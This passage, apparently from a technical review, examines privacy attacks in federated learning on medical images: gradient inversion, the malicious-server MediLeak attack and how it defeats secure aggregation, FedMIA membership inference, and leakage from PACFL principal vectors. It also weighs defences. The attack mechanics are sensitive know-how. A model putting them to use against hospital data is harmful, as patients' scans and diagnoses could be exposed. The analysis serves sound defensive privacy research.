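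The method needs a network whose first layer is fully connected and uses ReLU, but image models usually begin with convolutional layers. Zhu and colleagues argue that developers have little reason to choose fully connected networks for images. In their tests on small photographs, a fully connected network reached 51% accuracy, against 73% for a simple convolutional network and 86% for ResNet18, a common larger one. Their argument is much weaker for laboratory values and other tabular records, where fully connected networks are common. A table of blood results may therefore be easier to recover than an X-ray.

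### Searching for an image that fits the gradient

When division doesn't work, the server can guess. It has the model, so it can compute the gradient that any image would produce. Deep Leakage from Gradients, the method that *iDLG* improved on, adjusts a random image x̂ and label ŷ step by step to bring their gradient closer to the hospital's gradient g. In symbols, it minimises

‖∇L(x̂, ŷ) − g‖²

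A later method, Inverting Gradients, compares only the directions of the two gradients and adds a penalty for total variation, the difference between neighbouring pixels:

1 − cos(∇L(x̂, ŷ), g) + α · TV(x̂)

The penalty steers the search towards smooth, natural-looking images and away from noise that happens to match the gradient. Some guidance of this kind is necessary because quite different images can have similar gradients.

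*A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes how newer attacks use generative models trained to produce realistic pictures. These models improve reconstructions, but they can also make up what the pictures show. Zhu and colleagues tested an attack that searches only among the pictures a trained generator can produce. Its results improved when clients had more data or trained for longer, although such updates should reveal less about any one image. The attack failed with an untrained generator. They concluded that the pictures came mainly from the generator. Similarly, a generator trained on chest X-rays could give an attacker a convincing X-ray of somebody who was never at the hospital.

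### Batches, local epochs and batch normalisation

An X-ray of 224 × 224 pixels has 50,176 unknown values. A batch of 50 has 2.5 million, and the server still has only one averaged gradient to match. According to *ARES* (2026), the contributions of different images become entangled as the batch grows, so gradient matching often works well only for small batches of fairly simple pictures. Hiding the batch size is a weaker protection than using a larger batch. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (Bouros and Liavas, 2026) found that, in attacks on fully connected layers, moderately overestimating the batch size generally preserved or improved the reconstructions.

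Local training makes the search even harder. Zhu and colleagues tested nine attacks on clients that took many local steps and concluded that none could effectively breach clients' data in a realistic federation, even one without defences. Inverting Gradients did best among the attacks that only match gradients. When 100 clients had about 500 small photographs each and trained for one epoch in batches of 10, some of its reconstructions were vaguely recognisable. With ten clients, each holding ten times as much data, it produced only blocks of colour. It also failed with batches of 50 or with five local epochs.

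Under the settings in the earlier example, hospital A takes 100 local steps per round and hospital C takes 600, so gradient matching would probably fail against both. A small clinic is more exposed. In the same study, an attack that simulates the client's local steps recovered good pictures when each client had only about 50 images and the network was simple. A hospital that contributes a few dozen cases of a rare disease is closer to those conditions than one that trains on its whole archive.

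Many image networks also use batch normalisation. During training, each such layer subtracts the batch's mean from every feature and divides by the batch's standard deviation, so the gradient for one X-ray depends on the others in its batch. The layer also keeps running averages of the means and variances, which are used when the finished model is applied to a single patient. Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?*, point out that earlier attacks assumed these averages stay fixed, but in real training they change with every batch. The server therefore simulates the wrong network, and its simulated gradient doesn't match the real one.

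However, hospitals commonly send the running averages along with the weights, and these reveal information about the training batches. After each batch, the layer sets its average to 0.9 times the old value plus 0.1 times the batch's value. If the average moves from 0.50 to 0.53 in one step, the batch's mean was (0.53 − 0.45)/0.1 = 0.80. Hatamizadeh and colleagues built an attack that uses these averages to imitate the hospital's training and requires the guessed images to have matching statistics inside the network. The attack starts from an ordinary chest X-ray instead of noise.

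The attack recovered images from the update of a whole epoch, but only for clients the paper calls "high-risk". More local steps made the running averages less accurate and the gradients harder to match. If a hospital doesn't share its running averages, the attacker can't use them, but the server also has none to put in the shared model.

### Tests on medical images

These tests commonly use two measures of image quality. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure patch by patch, and identical images score 1. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures pixel error in decibels. At 20 dB the typical error is 10% of the full brightness range, and at 11 dB it is about 28%.

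*Sensitivity-Aware Differential Privacy for Federated Medical Imaging* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) and *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation* (Raggio, Bucher and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks by honest-but-curious servers. *Harvesting Private Medical Images in Federated Learning Systems with Crafted Models* (Shi, Haque and colleagues, 2024) tested MediLeak, an attack by a malicious server.

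| Test | Server | Images | Batch | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Honest but curious | Chest X-rays | 1 | Mostly 0.5–0.6 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Honest but curious | Photographs of the retina | 1 | From below 0.1 to just above 0.6; many under 0.3 |
| Raggio and colleagues | Honest but curious | Slices of brain MRI scans | 1 | 0.16 on average |
| MediLeak | Malicious | Chest X-rays | 100 | 0.99 (95% of images recovered) |
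| MediLeak | Malicious | Chest X-rays | 500 | 0.99 (81% of images recovered) |

Zheng and colleagues applied the attack of Hatamizadeh and colleagues to 100 images from each dataset, with a batch size of one to give the attacker the best chance. They regard scores of 0.5 to 0.6 as a sign of high vulnerability, which is debatable. The MediLeak study counts an image as recovered only if its SSIM exceeds 0.9, and part of a score of 0.55 may reflect the ribs, heart and lungs that all chest X-rays have in common. The wide range of scores for the retinal images is more informative, because it shows that the same attack recovered almost nothing from some patients' images and a good deal from others'. In the scheme Zheng and colleagues propose, each hospital first attacks its own images to find out which need the most protection.

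Raggio and colleagues studied four hospitals that trained a network to turn brain MRI scans into synthetic CT scans, which doctors use to plan radiotherapy. They ran Deep Leakage from Gradients for 30,000 iterations on one slice at a time and recovered only the rough shape of the head, with a PSNR of about 11 dB. This result is an upper bound on the risk, as they describe it, only in the sense that larger batches would make the same attack harder. A newer attack might recover more from the same system, because Deep Leakage from Gradients dates from 2019 and the network used batch normalisation, an obstacle that Hatamizadeh and colleagues designed their attack to overcome.

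For image models, sceptics are largely right to doubt that an honest-but-curious server can reconstruct patients' data from model updates. Successful attacks need very small batches and short local training, and even at a batch size of one, the reconstructions of medical images are partial.

### When the server alters the model

MediLeak places an extra module of two fully connected layers in front of the hospital's model. The server sets the weights in the first layer so that every neuron computes the average brightness of the image. Each neuron has a different threshold and responds only to images whose average brightness exceeds it.

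Suppose three X-rays have brightness 0.35, 0.45 and 0.60, and three neurons have thresholds of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. All three X-rays activate the first neuron, the two brightest activate the second, and only the brightest activates the third. The server has also set the second layer so that a given image has the same c at every neuron it activates. Subtracting the third neuron's gradients from the second's therefore cancels the brightest X-ray and leaves only the one with brightness 0.45. The server then divides the remaining weight gradient by the remaining bias gradient to recover that image.

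The server recovers an image almost perfectly if no other image falls between the same two adjacent thresholds. Images that share an interval come out mixed together. The server chooses the thresholds using a similar set of images, so that about the same number fall in each interval. This is easy for chest X-rays because large public collections exist.

Shi, Haque and colleagues simulated five clients that each took five local steps, and reconstructing the X-rays took less than ten seconds. The reconstructions showed small marks and notations from the originals. A model that detects COVID-19 did nearly as well on the reconstructed images as on the originals, with an AUC of 0.966 against 0.969, so the attacker could also diagnose the patients.

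Secure aggregation doesn't stop the attack. The server sends the altered module to one hospital and gives all the others a version whose thresholds are higher than any possible brightness. The other hospitals' images don't activate the neurons, so their gradients for the first layer are zero, and the sum that secure aggregation reveals for that layer is the target hospital's gradient.

Zhu and colleagues also found that this type of attack works. In their experiments, a closely related method, Robbing the Fed, recovered clear pictures with batches of 50 and with five local epochs, where gradient matching had failed. They object that the extra module damages the shared model. With it in place, ResNet18 failed to converge in 100 rounds, and with a simpler network the attack itself stopped working. But a server needs only one round to recover patients' images. Shi, Haque and colleagues suggest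 attacking in the first round, when the model's weights are still random and nobody would expect good results.

Hospitals could catch the attack by inspecting the model they receive. An extra module with identical rows of weights doesn't look like a random initialization, and two hospitals that compared their copies would see that they differ. The module can also be very large, because it needs at least as many neurons as there are images. Recovering hospital C's 6,000 X-rays at once would take 6,000 × 50,176 weights, or about 300 million, in the first layer alone. Recovering 500 at a time would take only about 25 million, and the server could repeat the attack over several rounds.

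Shi, Haque and colleagues recommend such checks but say that hospitals in current medical federations tend to trust the provider. Some attacks are also harder to spot because they only change the weights of the model's existing fully connected layers. *ARES* describes two of these, Trap Weight and Scale-MIA.

Zhu and colleagues also tested an attack in which one client targets the others by using the shared model to train an image generator. The generator produced recognisable handwritten digits but failed on colour photographs. The attack also needed an extra output in the shared model, which a client has no authority to add.

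### Testing whether a patient was in the data

Membership inference needs less information from an update than reconstruction does, because the attacker already has the record and only wants to know whether it was in the training data. One clue is overfitting, since a model usually has a lower error on scans it trained on than on similar scans it didn't, especially if the model is large and the dataset small.

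Another clue to membership is how closely the update aligns with a record's gradient. An update combines the gradients of all the hospital's records, so it points slightly in the direction of each one. In an idealised case, a hospital trains on B records in one step, and their gradients have equal length and are all at right angles to each other. The average gradient then has a cosine similarity of 1/√B with each member's gradient and zero with a non-member's. The similarity for members is 0.1 with 100 records and 0.013 with hospital C's 6,000.

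Even a similarity of 0.013 would stand out in a network with 27 million weights, like that of Raggio and colleagues, because two random directions there typically have a similarity of about 0.0002. Real scans resemble one another, and their gradients do too, so non-members also score above zero and the gap is harder to see. But the calculation still shows why members of small groups are easier to detect.

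Bai and colleagues describe a related test in which the server subtracts the candidate's gradient from the hospital's update. The remainder should be shorter if the update included that gradient and longer if it didn't. They also review a study of models that estimate age from brain scans, in which membership leaked more when the clients' data were non-IID, as hospitals' data usually are.

Repeated training lets the server check the same candidate record in every round. An early attack collected the gradients, internal outputs and errors from many rounds and trained a classifier on them. It needed some records known to be in the victim's data, which are hard to get from a hospital. *Analyzing Inference Privacy Risks Through Gradients In Machine Learning* (Li, Koike-Akino and colleagues, 2024) studied traits of the data instead of membership and found that an attacker who combines several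 rounds becomes more confident and more accurate. Averaging over more patients helps to hide a single patient, but the paper also found that larger batches made it easier to infer a trait that everyone in the batch shares.

A malicious server can test whether a hospital has a candidate's scan by changing the model to raise its error on that scan, then sending it out for training. If the hospital has the scan, training on it lowers the error again; otherwise the error stays high. The server can also plant a neuron that only the candidate's record activates and check whether that neuron changes after a single round.

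FedMIA, a recent attack for honest-but-curious servers, uses the other hospitals as a comparison group. Raggio and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. The server computes the gradient that the candidate's scan would produce in the current global model, and its cosine similarity with each hospital's update.
2. It fits a normal distribution to the scores of the hospitals it is not targeting, leaving out any that are suspiciously high. These scores show what non-membership looks like.
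3. It calculates how far up this distribution the target hospital's score lies. A score near the top suggests that the target hospital has the scan.

Suppose a scan scores 0.01 for hospital A, 0.03 for B, 0.02 for a fourth hospital D, and 0.05 for C. The three comparison scores have a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.01. C's score is three standard deviations above the mean, higher than 99.9% of the scores the distribution predicts for a non-member. The server learns that the patient was probably in the data and was treated at C.

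In the MRI-to-CT federation, FedMIA reached an attack AUC between 0.92 and 0.99 at all four hospitals, using the updates from the last of 20 rounds. This is the strongest result on medical data for a server that follows the protocol, but the conditions favoured the attacker, who had the exact MRI and CT scans. Each hospital had only 14 to 29 patients and used about 70% of them for training. The hospitals also had different scanners, so the attack may partly have recognised a hospital's equipment rather than a particular patient.

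Secure aggregation cut the AUC at the four hospitals to 0.23, 0.46, 0.56 and 0.54, with no noticeable loss in the quality of the synthetic CT scans. Raggio and colleagues call these values near-random, which is fair for three of the hospitals. But 0.23 is well below chance, and an attacker who reversed the ranking would get an AUC of 0.77. That hospital had only 15 patients, so the low value could be sampling noise.

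FedMIA needs each hospital's separate update, so it can't work as designed under secure aggregation. The server could still compare a scan with the combined update to test whether the patient was at any of the hospitals. A malicious server could isolate one hospital's contribution, as MediLeak does.

### What a match reveals about a patient

In *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, Domingo-Ferrer (2025) argues that the literature overstates these risks. In one example, Alice wants to know whether her neighbour Neil was in the training data. She knows his age, job and postcode, and finds that a matching record was there. Unless the data cover the whole population, the record could belong to somebody else with the same details, so Neil can plausibly deny that it is his. If several matching records have different incomes, she can't tell which is his.

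This argument is good when the attacker knows only a few general facts, but much weaker for medical images. No other patient shares Neil's MRI scan, so if an insurer or a former hospital holds it, a confident match with the scan identifies Neil.

He also cites a review in which no membership attack met all four of its conditions: a target that isn't overfitted, a competitive target model, reliable results and a reasonable amount of computation. Those conditions suit a finished model trained on a lot of data. But a server in a hospital federation sees every intermediate update, often from small cohorts, and FedMIA uses the other hospitals' updates for comparison instead of training many models.

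Reliability still limits membership tests, and it depends on what the attacker already suspects. Consider a test that detects 90% of members and wrongly flags 5% of non-members. If the server runs it on 10,000 scans, 20 of which were in the data, it flags 18 members and 499 non-members, so fewer than 4% of its flags are right. If an insurer runs it on one customer and already thinks there is a 50% chance that the customer is a member, a positive result is right about 95% of the time. The test is therefore poor for searching a population but can harm a person already suspected of being in the data.

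Domingo-Ferrer objects that an attacker who reconstructs images without having the originals has no objective way to tell a true image from a plausible one. This objection holds for gradient matching, particularly when the attack uses a generator, but not for Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's method, which checks each recovered record against the gradient.

He adds that images can't be rebuilt by running a membership test on every possible one, since there are far too many. Levi and Dagan (2026), in *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners*, prove that a good enough membership test makes reconstruction possible, but in a setting where the attacker designs the distribution the data come from. The test must also have a false-positive rate of order δ²/n², where n is the number of training records and δ is roughly the chance of failure. For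 1,000 patients and δ = 0.1, that is around one in a hundred million, far lower than any rate the medical membership tests have demonstrated.

Domingo-Ferrer therefore concludes that defences that severely reduce accuracy, such as differential privacy, may often be unnecessary. The FedMIA results still give a hospital reason to want some protection if its server operator can read its individual updates. Secure aggregation is a low-overhead first step if the operator can be trusted not to alter the model.

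Domingo-Ferrer concedes the case NIST describes, in which everyone in the data has the same disease, so membership reveals the diagnosis even if the data contain no column for it. A federation that trains a model to predict the course of a particular cancer, using only patients who have it, is in this position.

Membership in a mixed dataset reveals less, but still something. If 40% of hospital C's X-rays show tuberculosis, a person the server identifies as a member has a 40% chance of having had it, compared with perhaps one in a thousand in the general population. Because a scan's gradient depends on its label, the server can narrow this down further by computing the gradient with each possible label (tuberculosis, pneumonia or neither) and checking which version aligns best with C's update.

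## Data subspaces: what a few principal vectors contain

To attack a model update, a server has to work backwards through the training that produced it. Some clustering methods also have each hospital send a message computed directly from its records, such as the principal vectors in PACFL. The PACFL paper, *Efficient Distribution Similarity Identification in Clustered Federated Learning via Principal Angles*, argues that the server cannot reconstruct the records from these vectors. This holds for a hospital with hundreds of varied records, but not for very small groups of patients.

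### How PACFL groups clients

Each client arranges its data as a matrix D with one column per record and one row per feature, such as a pixel. It then computes the singular value decomposition (SVD):

D = U Σ Vᵀ

The columns of U are the left singular vectors u₁, u₂, …, each of length 1. The first is the direction along which the records are largest, in that it maximises the sum of (x · u₁)² over all records x. The second does the same among the directions at right angles to the first, and so on. Σ holds the singular values σ₁, σ₂, …, and the square of each is the sum for its direction. V holds the weight of each record in each direction. A truncated SVD keeps only the first p directions.

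Suppose a hospital has two patients with two measurements each, (3, 4) and (4, 3). Their first principal vector is (0.71, 0.71), the average direction of the two records. The squared lengths of the records add up to 50. The first principal vector accounts for 49 of that, and the second, (0.71, −0.71), accounts for 1.

The client uploads the first p columns of U and keeps Σ and V. In most of the PACFL experiments p was 3. The server then measures how far apart two clients' subspaces are by their principal angles. The smallest principal angle between subspaces 𝒰 and 𝒲 is the smallest angle between any direction in one and any direction in the other:

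Θ₁(𝒰, 𝒲) = min arccos( |u · w| / (‖u‖ ‖w‖) ), over all non-zero u in 𝒰 and w in 𝒲

The next principal angle comes from repeating the search among directions perpendicular to the pair already found. The absolute value is needed because u and −u span the same line, and an SVD can return either.

If a second hospital has the patients (3, 4) and (0, 5), its first vector is (0.32, 0.95). The dot product of the two hospitals' unrounded vectors is 0.894, so the angle between them is about 27 degrees.

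The server enters the angle for every pair of clients in a table, the proximity matrix. PACFL's designers give an example with four public image collections and two vectors from each. The angles are in degrees:

| | Photographs | House numbers | Clothing | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0 | 6.1 | 45.8 | 66.3 |
| House numbers | 6.1 | 0 | 43.4 | 64.9 |
| Clothing | 45.8 | 43.4 | 0 | 43.4 |
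| Handwritten digits | 66.3 | 64.9 | 43.4 | 0 |

Hierarchical clustering uses this table to group the clients. Each client starts as its own group, and the server repeatedly merges the two closest groups until no two are closer than a threshold β. With a threshold of 5 degrees, the four collections stay separate. At 10 degrees, photographs and house numbers merge. At 50 degrees, all four form one group if the server measures the distance between groups by their closest members.

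The smallest angle can make two clients look more alike than they are. If one client's vectors are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and another's are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the smallest angle is zero because they share one direction. PACFL therefore offers a stricter measure, the sum of the angles between the two first vectors, the two second vectors, and so on, which is 90 degrees in this example. But in PACFL's published comparisons, the sum always equals the number of vectors times the smallest angle, for example 12.3 against 6.13 with two vectors and 32.2 against 10.73 with three. Separate angles would rarely agree so closely, so these comparisons don't show that the stricter measure adds anything.

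Training then ran for 200 rounds in most of the experiments. The server keeps all the vectors so that it can compare them with those sent by clients that join later.

PACFL's advantage was largest when the clients differed most. In one test, where 100 clients each held 500 images from one of the four collections, PACFL reached 77.8% accuracy, against 63.7% for a single shared model. But IFCA, a rival method, reached 76.8% when set to four groups. In IFCA, the server sends every group's model to each client, and the client picks the one with the lowest error on its own data, so no principal vectors leave the client.

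PACFL's main advantages over IFCA are that it doesn't need the number of groups in advance and that clients download less. In a test on photographs in 100 classes, PACFL needed 1,992 Mb of communication to reach 50% accuracy, while IFCA needed 3,495 Mb. That saving matters for phones, but much less for a few hospitals with fast connections, which would be accepting more privacy exposure in return.

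### The argument that the records are safe

PACFL's privacy argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The client sends no records to the server.
2. It sends only two to five principal vectors out of about 500.
3. Therefore the server cannot reconstruct the client's data.

The premise that no record leaves the client is true in the sense that nobody uploads a patient's file. But each principal vector is a mixture of the records:

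uⱼ = (1/σⱼ) × (v₁ⱼ x₁ + v₂ⱼ x₂ + …)

Here xᵢ is the i-th record and vᵢⱼ is its weight in V. The vector has one entry per pixel, like a record, so anyone can display it as a picture. With a single patient, the principal vector is that patient's record up to sign and scale. For example, the record (3, 4) has length 5, so its principal vector is (0.6, 0.8). The sign is easy to guess because pixel values aren't negative, and losing the scale of an X-ray changes only its overall brightness, so a hospital that sends this vector has in effect sent the X-ray.

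The figure of 500 matches the number of images per client in the test with four collections, since 500 records have at most 500 principal vectors. Two to five vectors are at most 1% of that total, but they contain a larger share of the data because an SVD puts as much of the data as possible into the first few vectors. In the example of (3, 4) and (4, 3), one vector out of two accounts for 98% of the total squared size.

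In *Communication-Efficient Clustered Federated Learning in Non-IID Wireless Networks*, Isaksson, Cöster and colleagues (2026) used a variant of PACFL and sent enough vectors to retain 80% of the variance in clients' data on average. Four vectors were enough for handwritten characters, although the average client had 148 training images. Simulated radio signals required 56. The limit of two to five vectors is therefore a setting that users can change.

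A few vectors are still not enough to reconstruct the data of a client with many varied records. Very different datasets can produce the same vector. Two patients who measured (1, 2) and (2, 1) also give (0.71, 0.71), as would a thousand patients who all measured (2, 2). An image in the PACFL experiments has 3,072 values, so three vectors contain 9,216 numbers, while 500 images contain about 1.5 million. No calculation can recover 500 unrelated images from so few numbers.

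Keeping Σ and V on the client also helps limit leakage. *Federated singular value decomposition for high dimensional data* (2022) considers SVDs that several sites compute together. It treats as leakage both the vectors with one entry per sample and the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together. Its method avoids sharing the exact values of either. In PACFL, V holds the vectors with one entry per patient, and the server cannot rebuild D Dᵀ, the equivalent of the covariance matrix, without Σ.

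*A survey on Clustered Federated Learning* is more pessimistic. It puts PACFL in the highest of three risk levels for summaries that clients share, because research has shown that attackers can invert low-dimensional embeddings to recover the inputs. An embedding normally gives the attacker separate coordinates for each record, and PACFL sends none, so that research is weak evidence about PACFL, but the algebra gives a better reason for concern.

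### Small clients and unusual patients

If a client has no more records than vectors, the span of the vectors contains every record. Each record is a combination of the principal vectors,

xᵢ = σ₁vᵢ₁ u₁ + σ₂vᵢ₂ u₂ + …

and with three records the sum has at most three terms. A hospital that sends three vectors computed from three X-rays has dropped nothing from this sum. The server doesn't know the coefficients, but it now has to find three numbers per X-ray instead of 50,176. If it already has a candidate scan, it doesn't need the coefficients at all. It subtracts the part of the scan that lies in the span and checks whether anything is left. Nothing is left for any of the three patients, whereas an unrelated scan has practically no chance of lying exactly in a three-dimensional slice of a 50,176-dimensional space.

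Such small clients occur in practice. The smallest client in the handwriting data that Isaksson and colleagues used had four training images, as many as there were vectors.

Principal vectors can also reveal an unusual patient when there are more records than vectors. Suppose three patients have the measurements (3, 4, 0), (4, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 5). The first principal vector is (0.71, 0.71, 0), the average direction of the first two patients. The second is (0, 0, 1), which is the third patient's record up to scale, so a hospital that sent only two vectors would still reveal this patient. Real images are never separated this cleanly, because their pixel values aren't negative and the images all overlap to some extent. But in a small dataset, a scan that looks very different from the rest can pull a vector strongly towards itself.

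One patient has less influence on the principal vectors as the number of patients grows. If a hospital has two patients, (3, 4) and (4, 3), replacing the second with (0, 5) turns the first principal vector by about 27 degrees, from (0.71, 0.71) to (0.32, 0.95). If it has 500 patients of each kind, replacing one (4, 3) with (0, 5) turns the vector by only 0.04 degrees.

A change of that size would not affect the grouping, but a server that receives the vectors twice can measure it. Suppose a hospital has 500 patients with the measurements (3, 4, 0) and 500 with (4, 3, 0). Its first vector is (0.707107, 0.707107, 0). A patient with the record (1, 2, 2) joins, and the first vector becomes (0.707063, 0.707151, 0.000173). When σ₁ is much larger than the other singular values, the change caused by a new record x is approximately

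new u₁ − old u₁ ≈ (x · u₁ / σ₁²) × (x − (x · u₁) u₁)

The last bracket is the part of the new record that departs from the hospital's typical direction. For the new patient it is (−0.5, 0.5, 2). The server sees a change of (−0.000044, 0.000044, 0.000173). Rescaling this so that the last entry is 2 gives (−0.51, 0.51, 2). With X-rays, the result would be a picture of how the new patient's scan differs from a typical one.

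The calculation gives such a clear result only if one patient has joined and the other records are unchanged. PACFL collects the vectors only once, so the problem arises when a hospital sends them again, as it does with exact label counts.

Even where reconstruction is impossible, the vectors describe the hospital's patients as a group, which is the reason for sending them. Isaksson and colleagues acknowledge that the vectors leak information about a client's data distribution. In PACFL's example with celebrity photographs, some clients held photographs of smiling faces, others of faces with wavy hair and others of people in hats, and the resulting groups appeared to follow these traits. The privacy argument doesn't address this leakage, and measured attacks show how much a server can learn from it.

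### A separate set of vectors for each diagnosis

PACFL does not use labels, so it cannot distinguish between two hospitals that give different diagnoses to the same kind of X-ray. Isaksson and colleagues saw this problem in their radio data, where similar signals had different correct labels at different base stations. Grouping by principal vectors alone gave 43.4% accuracy, no better than the 44.3% of a single shared model.

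Pramanik, Kantarcioglu and colleagues (2026), in *FEDDAG*, address this by computing the principal vectors separately for each class. Each client sends a set of vectors for every class it holds, together with the number of records in the class. The server then compares two clients in four steps:

1. For each class, it finds the smallest principal angle between the two clients' vectors. If only one client has the class, it sets the angle to 90 degrees, and if neither has it, to zero.
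2. It gives the angle a larger weight if the two clients have very different numbers of records in that class.
3. It averages the weighted angles over all classes.
4. It combines the result with a second comparison, of model updates. Each client trains alone for two rounds and sends a random 1–2% of the entries of its update.

In a test on photographs where the researchers had changed some clients' labels, this grouping reached 67.8% accuracy, compared with 59.8% for PACFL. Adding a component that lets groups learn features from each other raised accuracy to 69.9%.

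The vectors that bring this gain also reveal more to the server. Under PACFL, hospital C would compute its vectors from all 6,000 of its X-rays, and the three patients with an uncommon lung disease would have almost no influence on them. Under FedDAG, C would compute a separate SVD for that disease. If C sends even one vector from it, that vector is close to the average of the three patients' scans, and the server knows their diagnosis and how many of them there are. If there were only one such patient, the vector would be that patient's scan.

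Pramanik and colleagues defend the vectors by arguing that they are linear combinations of the data and number less than 1% of the records in each class. The first point does not protect a single patient with the record (3, 4), because the vector (0.6, 0.8) is 0.2 times that record and so is also a linear combination of the data. The 1% limit would help if clients kept to it strictly, because each class would then have more than 100 records for every vector.

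But a hospital could not then send any vectors for a class with fewer than 100 patients, so the server could not compare hospitals on that disease. Rounding up to one vector would fail to protect the patients who need it most. The limit is also not firm. In their discussion of communication costs, Pramanik and colleagues put the number of vectors at 1–2% of the class size, but a worked estimate assumes ten vectors for a client with 500 records. If that means ten per class, and the client has ten equal classes, it would send ten vectors for each class of 50 records.

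If the number of vectors sent for a class depends on the class's size, it also reveals that size. If the number is set at 1% of cases and a hospital sends 24 vectors for pneumonia, the server can infer that the hospital has about 2,400 cases. Pramanik and colleagues suggest protecting the class counts with differential privacy, encryption or trusted hardware, a part of a processor that the server's operator cannot inspect. These protections would help only if hospitals also sent the same number of vectors for every class. For very small classes, that brings back the problem of having as many vectors as patients.

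### Secure aggregation, encryption and noise

For privacy-sensitive uses, the PACFL paper suggests adding secure aggregation, encryption or differential privacy. Secure aggregation doesn't fit the method, because it gives the server only a sum, and the server needs the angle between every pair of clients. If two hospitals send (0.71, 0.71) and (0.32, 0.95), the sum is (1.03, 1.66), and many other pairs of vectors have the same sum. The sum also depends on an arbitrary choice of sign. The second hospital's SVD could equally have returned (−0.32, −0.95), which describes the same line but makes the sum (0.39, −0.24).

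Ben Ali, Péninou and colleagues (2026), in *Encryption-Compatible Clustered Federated Learning via Distributed Expectation-Maximization over Metadata*, tested what happens when a server groups clients using only sums. They scored how well the groups matched the true ones, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Subspaces like PACFL's scored between 0.00 and 0.10, while summaries that used random projections of the data scored about 0.97. The researchers think adding the subspaces together probably destroys their geometry.

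FLAMECHE is designed to need only sums. Each client passes its records through an untrained network with random weights and averages the outputs for each class. The server sends out a centre for each group, and each client works out which centre is closest to its own averages. The server then adds up the encrypted averages of the clients in each group to get new centres, and the process repeats during training. The server never sees one client's averages unless that client is alone in its group. If three hospitals are split into more than one group, at least one hospital will be alone, and the sum for its group will be its own averages. The server also learns which group each client has joined.

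Hospitals could keep PACFL's vectors and hide them with other cryptography, such as homomorphic encryption, which lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers. Ben Ali and colleagues note that only simple operations such as addition are efficient. Clustering needs comparisons and other non-linear steps, which can take far too much time and memory. This is a strong objection when the clients are thousands of phones. Ten hospitals form only 45 pairs, so the computation might be manageable, but the server would still learn the angles and therefore which hospitals have similar patients.

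*Clustered Federated Learning* proposes a simpler disguise for model updates. All clients apply the same secret rotation to their vectors, which leaves the angles between them unchanged. For example, a quarter turn changes (0.71, 0.71) into (−0.71, 0.71) and (0.32, 0.95) into (−0.95, 0.32), and the angle is still 27 degrees. This should also work for principal vectors, since PACFL uses only angles. A rotated vector no longer looks like an X-ray, and the server can't compare it with a candidate scan. But every hospital must know the rotation, so all of them lose the protection if one hospital shares it with the server or also acts as the server.

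Differential privacy doesn't depend on a shared secret, but noise added directly to the vectors would have to be very large. In the worst case, when two directions are almost equally strong, one patient's data can rotate a principal vector by 90 degrees. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the standard formula for Gaussian noise then gives a standard deviation of about 7 per entry, compared with about 0.004 for a typical entry in the principal vector of a 224 × 224 X-ray.

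A better approach is to scale every record to length 1 and add the noise to D Dᵀ before computing the vectors. One patient can then change the matrix by at most a fixed amount, whatever the other records contain, so the noise stays the same while the signal grows with the number of patients. As a rough calculation, suppose hospital C shrinks its X-rays to 32 × 32 pixels and the first direction accounts for 90% of their squared size. With 6,000 patients and the same ε and δ, the noise would turn the first vector by about 2 degrees, which is small compared with most of the angles in the proximity matrix above. It would turn the weaker second and third vectors further.

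Neither PACFL's designers nor Pramanik and colleagues tested such noise, and Isaksson and colleagues leave it to future work. The noise would probably make vectors for individual diagnoses useless. For a disease with 100 patients, the noise in the same calculation would be about three times as strong as the largest signal that 100 records could produce, so the vector would point in an almost random direction.

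## How much shared subspaces and client groups leak in tests

When a hospital has more patients than vectors, its scans no longer fit the subspace exactly. But a scan still tends to lie closer to a subspace it helped determine, and several teams have based membership tests on this.

### Testing how close a record lies

Write U for the matrix whose columns are the principal vectors. The point in the subspace closest to a record x is U Uᵀ x, and the distance between the two is the residual:

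ρ(x) = ‖x − U Uᵀ x‖

The attacker computes the residual of a record it already holds and takes a small value as a sign of membership.

Suppose a hospital has the patients (3, 4) and (4, 3) and sends one principal vector, (0.71, 0.71). The server holds the record (0, 5) and wants to know whether that person was a patient. The nearest point on the vector's line is (2.5, 2.5), so the residual, the distance from the record to that point, is 3.54. If the hospital had treated this person instead of its second patient, including their record would have moved the vector closer to it, to (0.32, 0.95). The nearest point would then have been (1.5, 4.5) and the residual 1.58.

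With 500 patients of each kind, replacing one (4, 3) patient with a (0, 5) patient lowers the residual of (0, 5) only from 3.536 to 3.533. The server doesn't know what the residual would have been without that person, so it can't learn anything from such a small change.

Zari, Parra-Arnau and colleagues (2022) were the first to test this attack on PCA, in *Membership Inference Attack Against Principal Component Analysis*. PCA is the standard method for finding principal vectors, and it normally subtracts the average record first. Their attacker intercepts the vectors on the way to a trusted party. They note that the attack also applies when several parties send their vectors to an aggregator, and that each party's dataset is then usually smaller. They used census records with 14 attributes, business statistics with 13, face photographs with 450 pixels and handwritten digits with 784. They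 varied the number of records, N, and the number of vectors the attacker saw, k.

The attack improved as k grew and got worse as N grew. On the faces and digits, its AUC was always above 0.5 and still reached 0.9 with 1,000 records. It was much lower on the two tables of attributes, which Zari and colleagues explain mainly by the small number of attributes. X-rays have many more pixels than these pictures, so the image results are the better guide for hospitals. However, PACFL's clients send only two to five vectors, which puts an attacker at the weak end of the range.

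Zari and colleagues also added Gaussian noise to the covariance matrix (D Dᵀ divided by N) before computing the vectors, the approach estimated for hospital C in the previous section. With ε between 0.01 and 1, the attack AUC was only slightly above 0.5. The noisy vectors were still useful for the two tabular datasets but poor for the images. This method adds noise to every distinct entry of the matrix, which has 105 such entries for 14 attributes and about 101,000 for 450 pixels.

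### Gene activity from 261 people

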